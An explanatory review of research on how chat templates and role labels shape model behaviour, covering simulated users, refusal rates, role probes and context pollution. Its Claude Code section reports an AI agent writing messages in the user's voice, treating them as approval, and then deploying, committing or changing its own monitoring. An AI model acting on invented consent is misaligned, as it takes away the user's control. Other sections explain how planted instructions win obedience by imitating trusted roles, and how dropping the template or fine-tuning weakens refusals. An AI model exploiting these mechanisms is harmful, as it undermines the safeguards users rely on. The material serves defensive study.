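Researchers usually use the chat template when they ask chat models about their experience or self-knowledge, so their results reflect the format as well as the model. They could ask the same questions in the template and in plain text, and report how much the answers differ. This would not show which answer is true, and there is no reason to treat the plain-text answer as more candid. Maczan's experiment used small, open models and only ten prompts of each kind, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

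### Why assistant models make poor users

Developers often have a chat model play the user when they test another one, because testing with people is slow and expensive. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. They also trained models to write the user's part. The usual simulator had made the task too easy for GPT-4o, whose score in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when one of the trained models replaced it.

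Real users write short, vague messages and often give up if the assistant fails, while a chat model playing the user writes complete requests and keeps cooperating. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in model activations, mainly those of Qwen 3.5 9B.

They took 720 real dialogues, spread evenly over 24 types of conversation. The model wrote two reflections on each dialogue, one from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's, and another model discarded reflections that did not fit the perspective. Let $h(d, \text{user})$ and $h(d, \text{asst})$ be the activations at the first token of the two reflections on dialogue $d$. The user-role vector is the average difference over the set of dialogues $D$:

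$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \big( h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{asst}) \big)$$

Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out. But the model wrote both as replies to instructions, so the vector captures the difference between two perspectives a model can adopt, which may not match the difference between text under the user label and text under the assistant label.

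Steering towards the user made requests shorter and more casual. Their average score for resemblance to real users' messages, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the best layer and the strongest setting. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits that Jeong and colleagues tested, such as cooperativeness, pointed away from the user vector, though not strongly.

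The effect on giving up is less convincing. Jeong and colleagues had the model read 735 real dialogues turn by turn and predict when the user would leave. With strong steering, it predicted an early departure in 67% of them, up from 48%. But all the dialogues lasted eight turns, and the model predicted the right turn in only 4.4% of them, with or without steering.

In a tutoring test where the model played a confused maths student, steering raised its similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, while a detailed prompt with a profile of the student and typical message lengths scored 3.50. Steering increased the share of the model's messages that showed misunderstandings from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to the 21.5% for real students. But the steered model made mistakes too often, in 24.7% of its messages compared with 9.7% for real students. When the prompt described a particular student,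 strong steering made the model less like that student.

The masked loss could be a simple explanation for all this, since it trains a model on the assistant's part and never directly on the user's. Jeong and colleagues did not train models with different masks, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Training that rewards helpfulness could produce the same bias under any mask. Even a model that starts in the user's role tends to leave it. In 100 longer conversations, activity along the user vector declined over successive turns under all four prompts.

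### Refusals

Chat models also refuse harmful requests less reliably without the template. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small instruct models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and used an automated judge to count how often each model complied. They then trained the models further on harmless data, either in the chat template or in plain text, and tested them again.

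| Model | Original, template | Original, plain text | Trained further in the template | Trained further in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18% | 35.44% | 39.75% | 29.81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56% | 17.75% | 19.56% | 14.25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.69% | 33.94% | 30.81% | 17.81% |

The last two columns come from tests that used the template. For the original models, removing the template nearly tripled Llama's compliance, almost doubled Qwen's and raised Gemma's by about half. On SORRY-Bench, a second set of requests, compliance rose by 4 to 9 points. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the format.

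One reason for this dependence is where the model decides whether to refuse or comply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, this initial choice rests mainly on information gathered at the template tokens between the request and the reply, and much less on the request's own tokens. One component of Llama 3 8B focused on a noun in the request when the request was harmless, but on the word "assistant" in the header when it was harmful.

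The template tokens come after the request, so they can hold information about it, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens. Leong and colleagues consider the model's reliance on them for refusals a weakness, because anything that disturbs the information there can also disturb the refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at the assistant header clearly separate harmful from harmless content in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. The signal gets stronger as a harmful reply continues, but it is clear only at the header tokens. A defence can therefore insert a new header partway through a reply and check the activations there for signs of harm.

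The last two columns of the table show a different problem, in which harmless training data weakens refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, had already found that how much they weaken depends on the format. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on school maths problems, using templates that differed in their control tokens and in whether they included a safety prompt, a system message that tells the model to be safe. They measured the share of harmful requests that received an answer with the highest harmfulness score.

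Without a safety prompt in training or testing, this share rose from 2.75% before fine-tuning to 11.00% after it. With the safety prompt in both, it rose further, from 0% to 18.08%. When Lyu and colleagues trained without the safety prompt and added it only for testing, the share was 1.08%, and maths accuracy was 30.0% instead of 33.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Its share was 27.00% with the safety prompt in both and 4.50% with it only in testing.

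Fine-tuning on maths seems to weaken refusals mostly when requests use the format of the maths examples. If those examples contain the safety prompt, the model learns to answer every request that follows it. Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism well. They also added 2,483 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, which nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests but reduced them much less for unfamiliar kinds of request.

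Budathoki and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's token probabilities as well as from reference answers. In all three models, distillation in the chat template did more damage than distillation in plain text. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 16.04% to 51.36% after training in the template, but only to 19.18% after training in plain text. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests also moved much further after template training (a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original, where 1 means identical) than after plain-text training, which left it almost unchanged (0.97 to 0.99).

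They conclude that the small model's template is the main cause, but their follow-up test only weakly supports this. Using the chat template on just one of the two models did little damage, whichever model it was. Llama's HarmBench rate was 13.44% with the template on the small model alone and 11.44% with it on the large model alone, compared with 29.81% when neither used it. The match between the two formats may matter as much as the template itself, or mismatched pairs may have learned less.

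Budathoki and colleagues suggest training models in plain text and deploying them in the template. This lowers quality somewhat, since models trained in the template matched reference answers better. It may also shift part of the damage to plain-text use instead of preventing it. After plain-text training, Gemma's HarmBench rate rose by less than 3 points in the template but by 17 points in plain text. Llama's plain-text rate fell slightly, so this does not happen in every model.

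## How models internally represent who is speaking

Maczan's comparison with and without the template showed that the format around a message changes what a chat model writes. But we can't tell from a model's answers whether it represents who is speaking, because it could represent the role correctly without using it when it responds. Several researchers have therefore looked at the activations.

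In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained role probes, which are classifiers that estimate from a token's activations which role the model assigns to it. In their tests, these estimates depended far more on the style of a passage than on its "role tags", the paper's name for the tokens that mark a role in the template.

### How a role probe works

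If such a classifier is trained on ordinary conversations to predict each token's role from the model's activations, its accuracy doesn't show whether the tags affect the model, because tags and style almost always occur together. Text in a reasoning block has reasoning tags and also sounds like reasoning, with phrases such as "The user wants". The classifier could label nearly every token correctly by detecting those phrases.

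Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages of web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped five copies of each in different tags: those for a system message, a user message, a reasoning block, an assistant's answer and a tool result. Because every passage appears in all five roles, the classifier can't identify the role from the wording and must rely on how the tags affect the activations.

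A passage's position could also have indicated its role. In many formats the answer comes after a reasoning block, so the same passage would start later as an answer than as a user message. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression at each layer $\ell$. For a token with activations $h_{\ell,t}$, the probability of role $r$ is

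$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{\ell,r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}$$

where the weights $w_{\ell,r}$ and the constant $b_{\ell,r}$ are what the classifier learns for that role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought". Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the probabilities of the other roles. The probabilities add up to 1, so the probe has to divide every token among the roles it knows, even if the text resembles none of them.

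Before being used, a probe had to classify new web passages correctly and recover the roles in real conversations, although its training data contained none.

### Style against tags

The first tests used one conversation, in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then asks a follow-up question. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation through the model three times, once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with the whole text inside a single pair of user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

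| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the user's text and the assistant's answers scored only 3% and 5% for CoTness, so the probe separated the roles well. Removing the tags made almost no difference, even though they were the only difference between the roles in the training data. The reasoning scored only 2% for Userness when it was placed inside user tags.

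Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. The users' messages came from public collections, and each model wrote its own replies, so the assistant's text was in that model's usual style. This time the false tags marked text as a tool result.

| Model | Userness of user text, user tags | Userness of user text, tool tags | Assistantness of assistant text, assistant tags | Assistantness of assistant text, tool tags |
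|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

User-style text inside tool tags never scored above 20% for Toolness. The tags did have some effect, and in gpt-oss-20b it was larger than it looks in percentages, because a fall from 99.7% to 87.6% cuts the odds that a token is the user's from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. In the other three models, these odds fell by about half or less.

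Small changes in wording or spacing can change the CoTness score. Imitation reasoning that Ye and colleagues placed in user messages scored 79% in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the phrase "The user" lowered this to 65%, and rewriting the fragmentary sentences as normal prose lowered it to 42%. Reasoning in this model's format starts immediately after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The word "The" strongly raised CoTness only when it also had no space before it.

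A plain statement about who is speaking also shifts the representation. Ye and colleagues put one fixed instruction inside real tool-result tags and varied only the text around it, producing 212 versions. Some versions named a role in plain words, as in "The following text is from the user", and others copied message headers from other models' chat formats. About a quarter of the versions attributed the instruction to the user, and all of the versions in the top 5% for Userness came from this group.

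To identify system messages, gpt-oss-20b relied mainly on position. Untagged text at the very start of a sequence scored close to 100% for Systemness, while a real, correctly tagged system prompt that started at token 100 scored about 5%. The probe can't have learned this cue from its training data, because Ye and colleagues had kept position constant across roles. They leave open whether other models also rely on position, since developers train on system prompts in different ways.

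The role scores also predict behaviour. The model obeyed planted text more often when the text scored higher as coming from a trusted role.

### What the probes measure

Holding the text constant across tags means style can't help the classifier tell them apart, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier's scores are unaffected by style. Many sets of directions in activation space might separate the five tags on web text, and the regression finds only one. If style also moved activations along those directions, the scores would change even if the model represented style and tags separately elsewhere.

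The overlap is unlikely to be pure coincidence, because each style raised the score of the matching role, and the pattern held in four models. Ye and colleagues interpret the directions as representing whose text it is. But the directions might instead represent what kind of text is likely to come next, since both a reasoning tag and a sentence that sounds like reasoning make further reasoning more likely.

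The evidence also comes from only four models, all open and with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. In the web version of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues add that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but fewer had a clear linear representation of reasoning. Gpt-oss-20b's was unusually clear, so the neat result from the gardening conversation may not be typical.

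Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Mogford then asked whether the probe measures something that causes the model's behavior or something that only correlates with the cause.

To find out, Mogford steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This altered the CoTness score but hardly affected whether the model obeyed. As a control, Mogford also steered along a direction built from the difference between obeyed and refused requests. This should have changed the model's behaviour but also did very little, so the method was too weak to confirm or rule out the role explanation.

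A stronger method, activation patching, copies the activations for a passage from one run of the model into another. Copying them from a plainly worded version into a version that sounded like reasoning cut obedience from 75% to 25% over 16 requests. But a random change of the same size cut it just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the role directions. Two other findings are weak evidence against the role explanation. About 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions, and the score no longer predicted obedience once Mogford held style fixed.

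In a comment on Mogford's post, Ye agreed that the probe directions are downstream measurements and that steering along them does not work reliably. Ye instead bases the argument for causation on the 212 versions of the text surrounding the instruction. The instruction itself stayed the same, so anything that explained both its Userness and the model's obedience would have to respond to real tags and to claims about the speaker, and also affect obedience. In Ye's view, anything that does this is the model's representation of role or part of it.

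This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. A line that looks like a message header could also make the instruction more noticeable. In the original paper, Userness still predicted obedience after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that each version declared, which partly answers this objection. But the remaining differences were in formatting, which can also affect how noticeable an instruction is.

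Gupta and Tembey (2026) reused the method on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They compared texts containing planted instructions with 1,000 harmless texts in the same layout. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a random text with planted instructions scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

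The role score for planted text that the model obeyed was 0.822 in Qwen and 0.802 in Gemma, compared with 0.631 and 0.757 for planted text it did not obey. Higher role scores were therefore again linked to obedience, but the gap was small in Gemma. An attention-based score, which measured how much the model's last prompt token drew on the planted text instead of the user's task, did better on the obeyed texts, at 0.949 in Qwen and 0.887 in Gemma.

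Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory. They measured the Systemness of text inside a user message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of text inside a tool result. Gupta and Tembey also strengthened some of the planted texts with a line that presented the instruction as authoritative. Such a line appeared in 234 of the 569 texts that Gemma obeyed and 53 of the 800 that Qwen obeyed. It could raise both the role score and the chance of obedience without one causing the other. Their results make it less likely that the original finding was specific to the four models Ye and colleagues tested, but both new models are in the same size range as those four.

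### Neutral text under the assistant label

Ye and colleagues removed the assistant's tags from text that sounded like the assistant. A supplied turn does the reverse, putting the assistant's label on text from somewhere else. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested something close to this in 25 open models. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", none of them generated by the models, and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message.

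Let $D_{US}$ be the distance between a model's activations for the user and system versions of a text, and let $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ be the distances from the assistant version to the other two. Li and colleagues calculate

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

If the three versions are equally far apart, the ratio is 1. A small ratio means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio is 0.98 for the role names before any processing and 0.26 for the message text after the first layer.

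Li and colleagues say that a model has a "self-index" if its assistant version stands apart in this way in at least 80% of the test texts, at some layer beyond the first third of the network. Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard. The other twelve may still represent the role, because a probe can detect a difference too small to make the assistant version stand apart.

The models then answered a multiple-choice question about who had written the message. Seven chose "you" more often for the assistant version than for the others, and all seven were among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. However, a difference of only 10 percentage points was enough to count as recognition. Gpt-oss-120b chose "you" for 99% of the assistant messages and gpt-oss-20b for 77%, but EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for only 24%, compared with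 5% of the user messages.

Li and colleagues also edited the activations, which gave them the kind of causal evidence that Mogford could not get, though for a different behaviour. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, then replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less. The opposite edit made models claim user messages, with effects ranging from slight in GLM-5.3-Flash to strong in gpt-oss-20b. Changes along random directions had much less effect, and performance on simple multiplication was almost unaffected. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found a single direction that could make a model claim or deny authorship.

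A number-guessing game tested whether models use the same information when they aren't asked about it. One message said its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message had the assistant's label, and make a guess if it had the user's. Removing the assistant's values changed gpt-oss-120b from waiting in all 100 games to waiting in none. The same edit had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when it ran without reasoning, so models must also have other ways of tracking their role.

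These results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, who also tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Neutral text has no style that points to a role, so only the label can affect the answer. When style and label disagree, style has the larger effect on the probes. Li and colleagues did not test text whose style conflicted with its label, and Ye and colleagues measured activations and obedience without asking the model who had written a passage. It is therefore unclear whether gpt-oss-120b would say it had written a message that was labeled as the assistant's but sounded unmistakably like a user.

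The label's effect can also depend on small details of the template. Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block in earlier assistant messages when reasoning is off. When Li and colleagues removed the block by turning off the `preserve_thinking` setting, the number of layers at which the assistant version was distinct fell from 64 to 9, and the rate of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning off, the model seems to recognise its messages mainly by the empty block, but with reasoning on, it still identified 63% of them as its own without the block. Hiding the extra formatting tokens in the gpt-oss models weakened recognition only moderately.

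Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B acquired its self-index in training, perhaps through reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Qwen3.6's template removes old reasoning by default, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, given the 63%.

### Messages that Claude credited to the user

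Users of Claude Code have described cases in which Claude wrote a message that sounded like theirs and then acted on it. The programmer Gareth Dwyer reported two such cases from January in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). In one, Dwyer had asked Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the article with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about the message, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

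In the other case, Claude failed to complete a flight search and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and added, as if it were Dwyer, that it would check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected similar reports in April. In one, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history), then treated its own question as the user's approval. Edward James Young described Claude Code monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote messages that began with "Human:". Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it then followed. Young saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

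There are two main explanations, and they imply different things about the model's input.

| | Mislabelling by the software | Confusion in the model |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The harness put Claude's text under the user label | Claude wrote the text in its own turn and later took it for the user's |
| "That was your message" | An accurate reading of the input | A mistake about the input |
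| Tokens before the sentence | A user header | No user header |

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, partly because Claude was so confident about who had spoken. Claude Code does put a lot of automatic text under the user label. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) reports on 17,305 user-labelled entries in 88 Claude Code threads. People probably did not type 86.7% of these entries, which were mostly tool results, reminders and other text that the software had inserted. This makes the user label a poor guide to what a person has typed, but it does not show that Claude's own sentences ended up there.

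Dwyer later added in an update that readers had reported the same fault with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, often when a conversation was close to the context limit. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a post on the forum for another company's coding tool, Cursor, describes the fault with Opus 4.7 in May 2026. The user found blocks marked "Human:" in the conversation, including the answer "I choose B" in Chinese, which they had not sent. A fault in the model is a simpler explanation than similar bugs in two separate harnesses. But the post also mentions repeated lines about an interrupted response, which look more like notices from the software.

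Ye and colleagues cite reports of this kind as examples of role confusion. Their theory could explain why Claude obeys a sentence that sounds like the user, even if the sentence is in Claude's own turn, but not why Claude writes the sentence. The form of Young's messages suggests how Claude can do this without the software detecting it. "Human:" is ordinary text, so it does not end the assistant's turn as a closing marker would, and the model can write both sides of an exchange within one message.

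The two causes can also combine. A reader of Young's post described a case from late March in which Claude asked whether to commit its work and then received a notice that a background task had finished. Claude's next message began "Yes, please commit." If the software had sent the notice under the user label, Claude correctly recognized a new user message and was wrong only about its contents.

The model probably generated the messages that begin with "Human:". Dwyer's two cases could have either cause, because screenshots of the interface do not show the control tokens. A log of the exact token sequence would identify the cause. Role probes could then show whether the model represented the sentence as the user's, but they require access to activations, which Anthropic does not give outsiders.

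Anthropic does not seem to have published a diagnosis. The closest is its engineering post about a different fault, in which Claude Code kept dropping reasoning blocks from later requests. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic does not mention misattributed messages among the symptoms.

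Claude Code has since changed how it labels some of its text. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, proposed a fix for vLLM because newer versions of Claude Code had started sending system messages in the middle of the conversation, where vLLM accepted only user and assistant messages. A separate label would let the model tell automatic notices from the user's own words. Syraxius doesn't explain why Claude Code made the change, so it may be unrelated to the misattributed messages.

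## How earlier assistant turns shape later answers

Earlier assistant turns can influence later answers in unintended ways. If an earlier turn contains a wrong assumption or faulty code, the next answer often repeats the error. This happens whether the model generated the earlier turn or someone else supplied it.

Training may be one reason earlier assistant turns shape later answers. In the conversations that developers use for fine-tuning, the assistant's later turns normally build on its earlier ones. A model that learns to predict these conversations also learns to stay consistent with what the assistant has already written, even when that was wrong.

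Earlier turns also shape later answers through copying from context, which does not depend on the assistant label. Language models pick up patterns from their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. This is why developers can use invented exchanges as worked examples. A history full of wrong answers can act as examples too, and lead the model to give more wrong answers.

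A model may also infer from earlier turns what kind of speaker the assistant is. People who have made several mistakes in a text tend to make more, so further mistakes are a likely continuation when the assistant's earlier turns contain several.

Researchers have tested the effect much more thoroughly than these explanations. They have planted errors in the history, deleted the assistant's text, and varied whether the user or the assistant made a statement. The first and third explanations are untested because researchers have not compared models trained on more and less consistent conversations, or checked whether a model represents the assistant as careless. Copying has only indirect support.

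### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to the total and report only the new total.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested almost always got the first turn right. But even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If a model's accuracy per turn were a constant $p$, the chance of $t$ correct turns in a row would be $p^t$, which falls to $s$ after

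$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. With an accuracy of 99%, it would take 69 turns for the chance to fall below half. The models did much worse than that because their accuracy per turn declined as the conversation went on.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not lower the score just by being carried forward.

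Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, although in this experiment they supplied the earlier turns rather than letting the model write them.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, and all three became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window.

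Turning on reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning from the history helps. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier totals. This is possible because the user's messages contain every word, so a model can add up all the numbers again.

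The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a simpler task in which the model only had to add 1 at each turn, and its count stayed accurate. The paper attributes the difference to the dictionary lookup and two-digit addition in the earlier task.

Sinha and colleagues looked for evidence in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, since an agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

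Deleting old turns works well in the bookkeeping task, where Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns. It works because the task requires only the latest total from earlier turns, whereas a real conversation usually requires more.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Users often leave out details and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects 15 models. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each one into pieces.

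One of the maths problems asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, and each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

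When the user gave the instruction in pieces over several turns, average scores were 39% lower than when the user gave it all at once. Splitting the instructions had also changed their wording, so Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Scores were then 95.1% of the original, so the wording explains little of the drop. The models even had an advantage in the longer conversations, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

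Most of the drop came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (10th percentile). The good runs were only 16% worse in split conversations, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Even with sampling randomness at its lowest setting, the gap was still around 30 points for the two models they tested.

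Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill in the missing details with assumptions, and then rely on that answer after the user has supplied the real details. Their test of a remedy supports this. At the end of a split conversation, the user repeated all the information in one message:

| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
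| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Split over several messages | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Split, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Split, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |

In both the second and fourth rows, the last message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when an unsuccessful conversation came before it.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept only 64% and 61% of their original performance in the split conversations, about the same as the other models. Reasoning did prevent self-conditioning in the bookkeeping task, but the earlier answers there were bare numbers. In the split conversations they were long solutions, and Laban and colleagues suggest that models confuse the assumptions in them with the user's requirements. The reasoning models' answers were 33% longer on average, which left more room for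 assumptions.

### How much of its own side a model needs

If earlier answers make later ones worse, it may be better to leave them out. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections. Four models wrote replies: Qwen3-4B, a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2.

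Each model answered with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared each reply based on a reduced history with the one based on the full history, and judged which was better and which stayed more on topic. One researcher checked 80 of these judgements by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 92.5% of cases. The table shows how many models did about as well or better with a reduced history than with the full one.

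| What the model received besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and its answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Huang and colleagues set a lenient standard for "about as well", accepting even a statistically significant difference if the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. But summaries often did better than the full history, and they made the typical reply about 25% shorter.

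The summaries and the single exchange used roughly an eighth of the context. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* described three reduced histories instead of four and reported up to a tenfold reduction in context.

So little history is enough partly because many messages don't depend on it. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user messages after the first were self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again. The remaining 33.1% referred to earlier turns without such detail. Removing the assistant's earlier answers did little harm for self-contained requests. It did more harm for the other two kinds, where GPT-5.2's replies without those answers won only about 30% of the comparisons.

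In the main experiment, the answers in the history were what this report calls supplied turns. They came from the collections, where other models, such as versions of GPT-4, had written them, so the experiment did not test the models on their own words, despite the paper's title.

Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which each model's own answers went back into the history. The DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b then did better with all of the assistant's answers removed, although both had done better with the full history when other models had written the answers. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better replies with the full history. The DeepSeek result is fragile, because the full history did slightly better when the judge saw the final answers without the reasoning.

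A plausible explanation is that the quality of the earlier answers matters, not who wrote them. A small model may gain more from GPT-4's earlier answers than from its own, which contain more mistakes. Huang and colleagues did not test this directly.

Their maths experiment connects these results with those of Laban and colleagues. They ran 103 of the same split-up problems with and without the assistant's earlier answers, and accuracy partly recovered when those answers were left out. So the models' own premature answers cause some, but not all, of the accuracy loss in split conversations.

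Deciding when to drop the assistant's side is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the full history would give a better reply. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens, a modest saving, but its individual predictions were not very accurate (an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). One-sentence summaries of old answers look more useful for ordinary chat, though they would be risky if the user might later ask about a detail, unless the software can retrieve the original.

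### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from earlier answers to later ones. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot some data with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions. The model's code measured distances with the Jaccard formula. The user later asked for a different method, writing "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 rewrote the code for t-SNE but kept the Jaccard setting, which Huang and colleagues say is incompatible with the t-SNE solver in the code's software library. Without the earlier answers in its context, the model wrote code with standard settings.

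Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then repeated both titles in an abstract for a text that mentioned neither. When a user asked it to reflect on its tutorial about Python functions, it wrote the tutorial again.

To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations. It found pollution in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), with at least one polluted reply in 39.3% of the conversations. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed the request.

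They then tested whether any text of the same length would do the same harm. For the three most common kinds of pollution, they replaced the earlier answers with unrelated Wikipedia passages or code, kept the user's messages, and regenerated the replies. None of the 96 replies showed pollution.

This rules out length as the main cause, but it is limited evidence about the effect of the assistant label, because an unrelated passage contains no Jaccard setting to copy. Some of the original errors would probably have disappeared by chance if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the same history. A better test of the label would put the same faulty code in a user message and compare the results.

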